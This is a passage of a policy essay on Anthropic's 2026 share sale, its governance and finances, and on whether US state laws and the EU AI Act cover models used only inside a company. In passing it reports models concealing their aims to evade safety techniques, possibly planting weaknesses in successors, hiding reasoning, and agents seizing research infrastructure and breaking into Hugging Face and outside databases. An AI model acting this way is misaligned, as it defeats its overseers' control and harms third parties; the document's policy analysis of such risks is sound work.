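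The filing also set out a plan to use AI to build AI. Zvi calls this goal, "closing the loop", the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the company told investors Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of September's contributions to its code. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly.

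Anthropic had given many of these warnings before. A long list of risks also protects the company, since investors who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned. Zvi thinks the filing understates the danger. But Anthropic did give investors safety information that they could compare with later events. It said that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

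An investor could not have worked out from these statements how dangerous the unreleased models were. The passages that Nolan and CBS News quote do not name a model or state how often any fault occurred. The SEC's rules require a company to describe important products under development, but not to disclose what an unreleased model can do or how it behaved in tests. The spending figures are also vague, because training, research and internal use share one pool of computing power and Anthropic does not say how it divides the pool. The more specific warnings came from anonymous employees who spoke to Axios, several days after the shares began trading.

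Without the share sale, investors and the public would have had much less information about Anthropic. OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, so outsiders cannot read an equivalent document. Anthropic disclosed its finances when it wanted the public's money, which fits Jensen's argument well.

### Four founders can outvote the public

Ordinary investors in Anthropic own Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders owns a single Class F share, which carries no claim on profits but has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many Class A shares exist. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can outvote all public shareholders combined.

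Those general matters include electing some of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses the rest, who make up a majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore can't put anyone on the board against the wishes of the founders and the trust. The suppliers that bought shares alongside the public offering, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, have no votes.

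Anthropic can skip some of Nasdaq's governance rules because others control it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has expired, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace the board.

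Anthropic presents this arrangement as protection for its mission, and it may be. It warned buyers that it might take decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Founders who cannot be outvoted can delay a model for safety reasons even if shareholders object. But they can also ignore shareholders who think they aren't being careful enough. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, shareholder activists raised children's safety at annual meetings for years but could not make the company deal with it. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

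Lenders can influence a company without having votes. Under a deal from March, Anthropic may borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to help pay for leased chips. The interest rate is normally 9 per cent, but it rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and Broadcom could then convert the debt into shares at a discount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). This is the kind of influence Jensen had in mind, and it pushes Anthropic to keep selling. No comparable penalty is known for missing a safety target. Shareholders also have little reason to ask for one to cover the worst cases, because they can lose no more than they invested, however much other people are harmed.

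### The shares in November

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected two days before trading began. They opened on Nasdaq at $111.50 on 19 November. On 24 November, the day Axios published its report on unreleased models, they fell as much as 13 per cent and closed below $83 for the first time.

Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) described the cause as "not immediately clear", so the fall doesn't show that investors were punishing the company for dangerous models. There were several other possible causes. Technology shares had been falling for days. A filing the evening before had shown that Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold more than $280 million of stock, according to CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. The price had also dipped below $83 before the market opened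 that morning.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, saying that it wanted to meet its safety goals first. Its shares closed up 15.9 per cent that day, at $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article for investors, lists other possible reasons for the rise, including talk of strong November sales. Funds that track MSCI's share indexes also had to buy the stock that day, because Anthropic was joining the indexes at the close. Another German article, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), says that outsiders cannot tell which factor mattered most. The shares later reached $119.98, higher than on their first day.

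Both price movements could mean that investors dislike danger and like caution, or that hardly anyone traded on safety on either day. Economists usually test such claims by comparing a share's movement with what its past behaviour would predict, over many similar events. Anthropic's shares had traded for only three days before 24 November, which leaves little past behaviour to base a prediction on.

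Even if investors were proven to have reacted, their reaction would only be monitoring. The rise on 30 November added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, but the company received none of it because investors were trading shares among themselves. A low share price does hurt a company indirectly, because its next share sale raises less money and its stock options, of which Anthropic has 1.77 billion outstanding, become less useful for keeping staff. A developer that never meant to sell shares again would only have to worry about keeping staff.

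Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. It was announced six days after the Axios report, so pressure from employees, politicians or shareholders may have contributed, but the share price can't show whether it did.

### How long the money would last

Anthropic has more money than almost any young company in history, which raises the question of whether it could already do without customers. At the end of June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.7 billion together. Set against commitments of roughly $800 billion, that is a ratio of about six to one. Both figures have since grown:

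| | Cash and short-term investments | Computing commitments | Commitments per dollar of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **End of June, with outsiders' sum of the deals** | $131.7 billion | about $800 billion | $6.10 |
| **End of September, from the amended filing** | about $132 billion | $895.4 billion | $6.80 |
| **September figures plus the share sales** | about $250 billion | $895.4 billion | $3.60 |

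The last row adds the $91.6 billion that Anthropic received from the public offering and the $26.0 billion from its suppliers, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. It excludes fees and anything the company has earned or spent since September.

Reserves can't cover the whole bill, but it isn't all due at once. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If Anthropic stopped selling and earned nothing else, it would have about $180 billion left after the first year. If the remaining $378 billion were paid evenly through 2030, it would come to $116 billion a year, and the reserves would run out in the spring of 2029, after about two and a half years. Without the November share sales, they would have run out a year earlier.

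This counts only the computing bill, so salaries would shorten the time. The total also leaves out at least $145 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on chips from Google and AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026). But Anthropic could save money by cancelling some deals. Its contract with SpaceX's AI unit, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Most of the others have no such exit. Of the $518 billion in an earlier draft, about 80 per cent was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

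So Anthropic is not self-financing, and reserves alone could not replace its customers for good. Still, two and a half years is a long time in this field, and it includes March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A developer that expected its models to transform its prospects by then might risk relying on its reserves, and shareholders without a majority couldn't stop it.

To do without customers permanently, the company would need about $116 billion a year from other sources. Its sales to customers were running at an annual rate of only $68 billion in the third quarter. Earning $116 billion in interest at 4 per cent a year would take savings of $2.9 trillion, about twice what the whole company was worth at the end of November. A business built on Claude, in drug discovery or finance for example, would have to become one of the largest in the world to bring in that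 much.

The bill could also shrink. Commitments for 2031 to 2045 average only about $30 billion a year, which a successful software company could pay, but they cover only chips already ordered, and a developer that ordered no more would presumably fall behind. The bill would most plausibly shrink if training became much cheaper and rivals didn't do correspondingly more of it. So far, orders have grown as costs have fallen.

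Revenue from customers lets Anthropic rely less on investors, since its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. If it gave up those customers today, it would need investors again within a few years, and they could ask for almost anything in return. Safe Superintelligence already depends on investors in this way. Investors would lose this leverage only once income from other sources covered the company's costs.

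### Disclosure after the last sale

A listed company has to keep reporting even if it has no customers. American law requires audited accounts every year, interim reports, and prompt notice of certain events, such as a change of control or a director's departure. These duties come with the listing, whereas some state safety laws depend partly on revenue. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude, it would have to explain why its revenue had fallen and how it planned to pay for its chips. Outsiders would at least know that the company had withdrawn its models and roughly what it was spending on them.

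Investors might learn little about the models themselves. A listed company must be truthful in what it says, but it has no general duty to reveal everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule, only over omissions that make another statement misleading. A developer that said "we test every internal model for deception" would therefore take a greater legal risk by hiding a bad result than one that had never mentioned testing.

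Security incidents come closest to an exception. A 2023 SEC rule gives a listed company four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule defines a cybersecurity incident in terms of threats to the company's own systems. If OpenAI had been listed in July, its agents' seizure of part of its research infrastructure might have qualified. Their break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious for outsiders but might not have qualified by itself.

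A private company escapes nearly all of this. It can tell selected investors whatever they negotiate for and have them promise secrecy, as Safe Superintelligence apparently did with Nvidia. Fraud law still applies when it sells shares privately, but a self-financing developer wouldn't need to sell any. Congress generally requires a private company with more than $10 million in assets to start reporting once 2,000 people hold its shares, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Shares that employees receive as pay usually don't count, so a developer owned by its founders and staff could stay private indefinitely.

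A listed company can also leave the stock market by buying back its shares. This would currently cost Anthropic far more money than it has. It would be more realistic for the rich, self-financing company in the argument, which would also have more reason to do it.

### A parent that pays the bills

Some developers get their money from a single owner. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and pays for its work with advertising income. The Chinese developer DeepSeek began in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng runs both, and he told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the shortage of advanced chips was.

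A parent company can monitor a laboratory far better than a shareholder can, because it can read internal reports and question anyone it employs. It also has nearly complete influence, since it sets the budget and can replace the managers. But it may not use that power to restrain the laboratory, because the two may have the same interests. At DeepSeek, one person has run both the laboratory and its parent.

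The public can see less when a laboratory is part of a larger company. Alphabet, Google's listed parent, reports DeepMind's costs within a wider category of group spending, so its shareholders can't see the laboratory's budget separately. DeepMind's British company does file its own accounts, which have shown income mostly from the rest of the group. Alphabet's size also makes disclosure less likely, because a fault in an internal model that would be material to a company dependent on that model may be trivial to one with hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, so outside shareholders are no better placed to insist on disclosure than Anthropic's are.

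As a private fund, High-Flyer does not owe the public even that much. Yet DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models and detailed papers on how it built them, so outsiders know more about those models than about Claude or Gemini. Liang chose to publish, and nothing in DeepSeek's funding would stop him from keeping the next model's weights and methods private.

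## Which legal duties remain when nothing is released

A developer must still obey the law even if no investor can pressure it into disclosing anything. Which legal duties apply depends on what triggers each one, and the trigger is often a release.

The table shows the duties a hypothetical developer would have under the main American and European laws as they stand in December 2026. The developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in New York, Chicago and Dublin, and it earned $2 billion last year from other businesses. It has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its whole staff uses the model every day to write code and run AI research, and nobody outside the company will ever have access. Only California's law and the EU's are in force. New York's starts on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's in 2028, and the federal proposal is still a bill.

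| Duty | What triggers it | Owed with no release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws: public transparency report** | Making a frontier model available to a third party | No | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations. Illinois: up to $3 million per violation |
| **State laws: published safety framework** | Being a large frontier developer | Yes | As above |
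| **State laws: confidential summaries of internal risks** | Being a large frontier developer that assesses those risks | Yes | As above |
| **State laws: incident reports** | A critical safety incident | Yes | As above |
| **Illinois: yearly independent audit** | Being a large frontier developer | Yes, from 2028 | Up to $3 million per violation |
| **Federal bill: code, data and weights on request** | Developing an advanced system for use in commerce | Arguably | At least $1 million per day, and a ban on release |
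| **EU AI Act: duties on general-purpose models** | Placing the model on the market | Disputed | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws. The imagined developer therefore became a "frontier developer" when its training run began. It is also a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, because it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

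SB 53 ties one major duty to release. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The imagined developer could therefore have METR test its model for a month without having to publish a report on it.

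SB 53 doesn't define "third party", which could matter to a company that earns its money from its own businesses. If the developer lent the model to a sister company that ran a hedge fund, lawyers could argue either way about whether this was a deployment, because the statute defines affiliates but uses the term only to add up revenue. Selling a drug that the model helped to discover would surely not be a deployment, but selling software that passes customers' questions to the model probably would be.

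Three other duties apply to internal models. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those internal risks. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

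SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so SB 53 would not require the imagined developer to report that spies had copied its model if nobody was hurt. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. (A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.) The deception clause fits internal models best. The break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

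Amendments to California's bill removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up close to SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendment, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), copies most of California's wording, including the definition of "deploy". It is stricter in places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, their frameworks must be detailed, and a company needs the regulator's agreement to send its summaries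 less often than every three months. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final version cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register with its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Kwon and Casper point out that California has no equivalent and relies on officials to work out which companies the law covers. Officials should find it harder to identify a company that sells nothing than one that sells a famous chatbot.

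RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the imagined developer closed its New York office and kept the model off computers there, it might escape the law. A company with a public chatbot can't do this easily, because New Yorkers will use the chatbot. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws cover any developer with users in California, New York or Illinois, which means "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". A developer without users has more freedom to choose its regulators, because it can choose where to work.

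### How much use is "extensive"?

California and New York both require a company's safety framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither statute defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long or how heavily staff use the model, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output.

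The imagined developer's use is extensive on any of these readings, but when it became extensive is much less clear. Suppose ten researchers got the model on a Monday, 200 engineers had it by Friday, and a month later it was running experiments overnight. The company could say that extensive use began at any of those points, and the later the date it chose, the longer staff could use the model before the review. Counting people could also mislead, since ten researchers might run 10,000 copies of the model at once.

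Kwon and Casper treat the phrase as a key trigger for regulating internal use. It seems less important than that, because it governs only this one review. The duties to manage internal risks, summarise assessments and report incidents apply to any amount of internal use. A company that interpreted "extensively" very narrowly could postpone a review, but it would still have to follow the rest of the law. The company could also define the word in its own framework, and the state could then fine it for ignoring that definition.

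New York's Department of Financial Services might settle the matter by making rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to do so under RAISE as broad.

The duty to send summaries is loose in another way. It covers "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise. The developer couldn't avoid assessments indefinitely, though, because its framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, and it must follow that framework.

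### Auditors in Illinois and a bill in Washington

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. Its transparency report is also due at release, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its other requirements largely follow those of the other two states. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists risks from internal use among the framework's subjects, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes quarterly summaries of internal risks and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

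Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, even if it releases nothing. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's safety framework provisions and assesses its internal controls (DLA Piper, 2026). An outside auditor would therefore review how the company manages its unreleased models, although against a framework that the company wrote.

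Illinois's AI accountability bill carries a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation, according to a regional news report published shortly before the governor signed it (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems and require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, which is far more than any state requires. A developer that refused could not deploy its system. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a company that never meant to release anything. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill has no way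 to enforce its requirements on purely internal systems. However, the bill also sets a penalty of at least $1 million per day for violations, which could hurt such a company if the duty to cooperate covers internal systems.

As written, the bill might cover a system that is never released. Its duty applies to anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and Kwon and Casper think that automating a company's research arguably qualifies. But officials would have to know about the system before they could ask for its weights. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

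### Four routes into the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. It has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system, such as a coding agent, is a model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it do something. The most relevant duties require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Those duties depend on "placing on the market", the Act's term for first making a model available commercially in the EU.

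The Hugging Face break-in, in which an internal model played the largest part, gave this distinction some practical importance. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned in Lawfare that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". The most detailed argument for that position comes from Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research. He finds four routes by which Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, might cover a system that only its developer uses:

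1. **Putting a system into service.** The Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If the imagined developer gave its Dublin engineers a coding agent, this would seem to apply.
2. **Placing a system on the market.** This means supplying it for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Pistillo points out that another EU regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity.
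3. **Using a system in the Union.** The Act covers "deployers" based or located there, and it defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The Dublin office might be one.
4. **Using a system's output in the Union.** If staff in San Francisco ran the system and sent the results to Dublin, the Act might apply even though the system itself never left California.

The first route looks strongest, because the definition includes the words "own use". Pistillo himself doubts the second, because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves hardly any difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. All four routes require some connection with the EU. If the developer closed its Dublin office and sent nothing to Europe, the Act would probably not apply to it at all.

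A further difficulty is that the four routes concern systems, and the Act's heaviest duties on systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring. A tool that ranked job applicants in Dublin could be high-risk, but a coding agent presumably isn't, so its developer might be subject to the Act and owe very little under it. To bring in the duties on systemic risk, which apply to models, Pistillo has to argue that the Act also covers the model inside the system.

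### Two sentences in Recital 97

Pistillo does this with Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act. Under that recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". On Pistillo's reading, the imagined developer put a system into service when its Dublin engineers started using the coding agent, so the model inside the agent counts as placed on the market even though nobody bought it. Models need tools and permissions to do much useful work, so this would cover nearly all serious internal use. Kwon and Casper reason the same way.

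Another sentence in the same recital favours the developer. Under it, the duties on models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to offering others a product or service, and people's rights aren't affected. Law firms that advise companies on the Act tend to read this sentence literally and conclude that the duties generally don't cover purely internal use. Pistillo quotes the sentence only in a footnote, but it is the biggest problem for his argument, because "in any case" suggests that the exception applies even when the company has built the model into a system.

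Guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, give Pistillo some support. He notes that their examples of models placed on the market include one "used for internal processes". Read together with the recital, though, the example presumably covers only internal processes that a product depends on or that affect people's rights.

If that is right, the imagined developer's duties depend on how it earns its $2 billion. If the money comes from selling accounting software in Europe, and the model writes and maintains that software, the model could be essential to a product and the duties on systemic risk might apply. If the company uses the model only for research unconnected with anything it sells, it has a good claim to the exception, and a laboratory that sells nothing has an even better one.

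The condition about people's rights could make the duties apply to some research models after all. For example, an agent that broke into a database of patients' records would affect the patients' rights. But it would be strange if duties meant to prevent such an accident began only after it had happened.

Recitals also can't override a law's articles, although the EU's Court of Justice uses them to interpret the law. Pistillo relies on this rule to discount a different recital, about scientific research. He could also use it against the exception for internal processes, but it would weaken the sentence about building models into systems, which his argument needs. Article 2 mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market from the definition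 of a general-purpose model, so a model that never reaches the market might never meet the definition.

Pistillo also argues that if internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them were exempt, the Act would cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones. This is a persuasive reason to change the Act, but it is less persuasive as evidence that the Act already covers these models and systems. Pistillo concedes that the result might be consistent with lighter duties for models than for systems.

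A company that intends to release its model later has less room to argue that it has no duties during internal use. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to managing systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, so it would cover six months of internal use before a launch. If a company used the same model in the same way but never launched it, whether any duty applied would depend on the disputed reading of Recital 97.

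### Science, products and fruit flies

Article 2(8), one of the Act's two research exceptions, covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service or onto the market. Pistillo reads it as applying only until staff start using the system for real work. On this reading, it could exempt an experiment with a half-trained model, but not the imagined developer's daily use of a finished one.

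Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The imagined developer also uses its model to write ordinary software, so the model does not qualify. A more careful company could train a separate model and use it only for AI research. The exemption would then depend on whether improving AI counts as scientific research.

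The Act doesn't define scientific research, but another recital contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. In that regulation, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes developing the substance further or improving how a factory makes it. He infers that a small model trained to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, as would a simulated fruit fly that Google DeepMind helped build to study how animals move, but that using a model to make the next one more capable would be product-oriented.

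A self-financing developer could argue that its research isn't product-oriented because it has no product. Pistillo's comparison with chemicals law suggests otherwise, since a chemical company that develops a substance further is doing product-oriented research under the chemicals regulation even if it has never sold any. But courts don't have to borrow from chemicals law. Pistillo acknowledges that the EU's data protection law takes a broad view of scientific research, including privately funded work and technological development, and that some science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is done on an enormous scale. A judge who started from those examples could exempt a great deal of AI research.

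Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, calls the Act's application to internal use "an open question". No known court ruling or Commission decision has yet settled whether the Act covers a frontier model that stays inside the company, what "purely internal" means, or whether automated AI research counts as scientific research.

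Even if Pistillo is right, some of the Commission's powers would be of little use. It can restrict the sale of a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the market, but neither would affect a company that had never sold the model. That leaves fines, whose size depends partly on revenue.

### When the sales stop

So far the imagined developer has had $2 billion in revenue. Under all three state laws, it would stop being a large frontier developer if its revenue fell to $500 million or less. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3 per cent of 500 is 15. Treating a euro as worth a dollar for simplicity, the rules work out like this:

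| Revenue in the previous year | Large frontier developer in the three states? | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | No | €15 million |
| **400 million** | No | €15 million |
| **2 billion** | Yes | €60 million |
| **68 billion** | Yes | €2.04 billion |

The last row uses Anthropic's annualised sales to customers in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had no turnover for a full financial year, the EU's maximum fine in the following year would fall by more than 99 per cent. Anthropic's computing payments for the twelve months from September come to about $8 million an hour, so it would spend as much as that reduced maximum in roughly two hours, and as much as California's $1 million maximum in about seven and a half minutes. Regulators can fine a company for each of several violations, but there would have to be a great many before the fines mattered.

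The state thresholds have a bigger effect, because they decide which duties a company has. Suppose a developer stops selling on 31 December 2026 and has no other revenue. It would remain a large frontier developer throughout 2027, because California and New York use the previous calendar year's revenue. On 1 January 2028 it would lose that status, along with its duties to publish a framework and send summaries of internal risks. Illinois's audit requirement begins the same day, so the developer would never have to undergo an audit.

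A few of California's duties apply to frontier developers of any size. The company would still have to report critical safety incidents, and it could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who went to the authorities. But the $1 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without facing that penalty. Employees would be better protected because they could sue over retaliation themselves.

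Before the amendments, New York's law used computing power to decide which developers were large, according to Morrison Foerster. A company that sold nothing could meet that test by training big enough models. The legislature replaced it with California's revenue threshold, which such a company could fall below, to bring the two laws closer together.

### Would other income count?

SB 53 refers to "annual gross revenues" without defining them or limiting them to income from AI. Revenue from accounting software or drugs would surely count. Revenue from affiliates would too, meaning any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. Google DeepMind is therefore covered because of Alphabet's advertising revenue, even if DeepMind never sold a model. A billionaire's private laboratory would also be covered if the other companies he controlled had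 enough combined revenue.

Money from investors and lenders isn't revenue in the ordinary sense, so Safe Superintelligence is probably not a large frontier developer, regardless of what models it has trained. Interest on its savings might count, but at 4 per cent a year, even its full $8 billion of reported funding would earn only $320 million. At that rate, a company would need $12.5 billion in savings to reach the $500 million threshold through interest alone. Nvidia's revenue would put the company far over the threshold if Nvidia controlled it, but a minority stake doesn't normally give control.

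Financial trading is harder to classify. If a developer used its model to buy shares for $10 billion and sold them for $10.4 billion, its gross revenue might be the $10.4 billion from the sales or the $400 million gain. It would be a large frontier developer only if the $10.4 billion counts. Savings don't count either way, so a model that did research worth $1 billion to its owner would add nothing to the owner's revenue.

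The thresholds therefore exempt fewer self-financing developers than they seem to. To pay for frontier research without customers for its models or money from investors, a company has to earn billions of dollars a year elsewhere, and most ways of earning that much produce revenue. A company that replaced Anthropic's customers with $116 billion a year from other businesses would remain a large frontier developer, and the EU could fine it up to about €3.5 billion. The companies most likely to be exempt are those funded by investors or savings, and a few whose earnings "revenue" may not cover. In the EU, a parent company's income is less certain to count, because the Act refers to the provider's own turnover.

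California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" ones. The legislature would have to pass any change. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices the state still faces in carrying out the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would be one option. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets the definition, which would be difficult if a private company published neither its revenue nor its spending.

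## Whether regulators and inspectors inside the company could know enough

Revenue is one of the easier facts to check about an AI developer, because banks and tax authorities have records of it. A regulator would have much more trouble finding out what an unreleased model can do and what the company's staff let the model do. With no released model to examine, it would depend on the company's own filings, on employees willing to talk, and on what outsiders can see of the company's buildings and purchases.

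### What would still reach a regulator

A large frontier developer would still register in New York, send California and New York confidential summaries of its internal risks, and report critical safety incidents. The company writes all of these documents. Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries need not include the test results behind them, and that neither state can independently verify them. New York's register would show that a developer exists but not which models its staff use.

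Employees could fill some of the gaps. Without the people who spoke to Axios in November, the public would not have heard that the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning. But an official can't test an anonymous account, and an engineer may know only what their own team's agents do. Legal protection also varies by state. Safety staff in California can sue over retaliation, but Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's act as it stood in January 2026.

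Chips and electricity are harder to hide. Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ per second, so they would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the 10²⁶ operations that bring a developer under California's law. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts, and the electricity supplier will certainly know about it. (These are rough figures for chips sold in 2023. Newer ones need less electricity for the same work.)

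Inspectors can learn more from a company's electricity use if it has no customers. A company that serves millions of people may use most of its chips to answer their questions, while one that serves nobody is probably using them to train models, run experiments or do its own work. But an electricity meter can't distinguish between those last three uses, and a company with more efficient software could make much more progress with the same amount of electricity.

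### Needing to know before being allowed to ask

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Suppose an official in Sacramento suspects that a private laboratory with no products has trained a very large model. California's law covers the laboratory only if the training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and the records of that training are on the laboratory's own computers. She needs those records to show that the law applies, but she may have no right to demand them until she has shown it. The federal bill's power to demand code and weights has the same weakness.

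A prosecutor may still be able to subpoena records on reasonable suspicion, and a bill for 140 megawatts of electricity could help justify that suspicion. Compulsory registration helps more because the company has to come forward before anyone asks. It would help most if it were triggered by spending or computing power, since a company could fall below New York's revenue threshold by no longer selling.

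Even the reports that officials do receive may be out of date. California and New York expect a summary of internal risks about every three months, and neither law defines which changes require a new disclosure in between. In the EU, the developer decides whether a change is important enough to reopen its safety justification. If engineers retrained their model every week, each summary would arrive about thirteen versions after the last. Anthropic's policy already covers a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. At that speed, about six months of progress at the old pace would happen between summaries.

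More frequent reports would not entirely solve this. An internal agent may call on other AI systems, edit the software those systems depend on, and start training runs that shape its successor. Kwon and Casper doubt that any single check, such as a periodic audit, could capture the combined risk of these actions.

California's experience so far supports some of these concerns. In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and colleagues review the year since the state passed SB 53. They describe the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious risks. During that year, models were documented exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases, risks that had previously been hypothetical.

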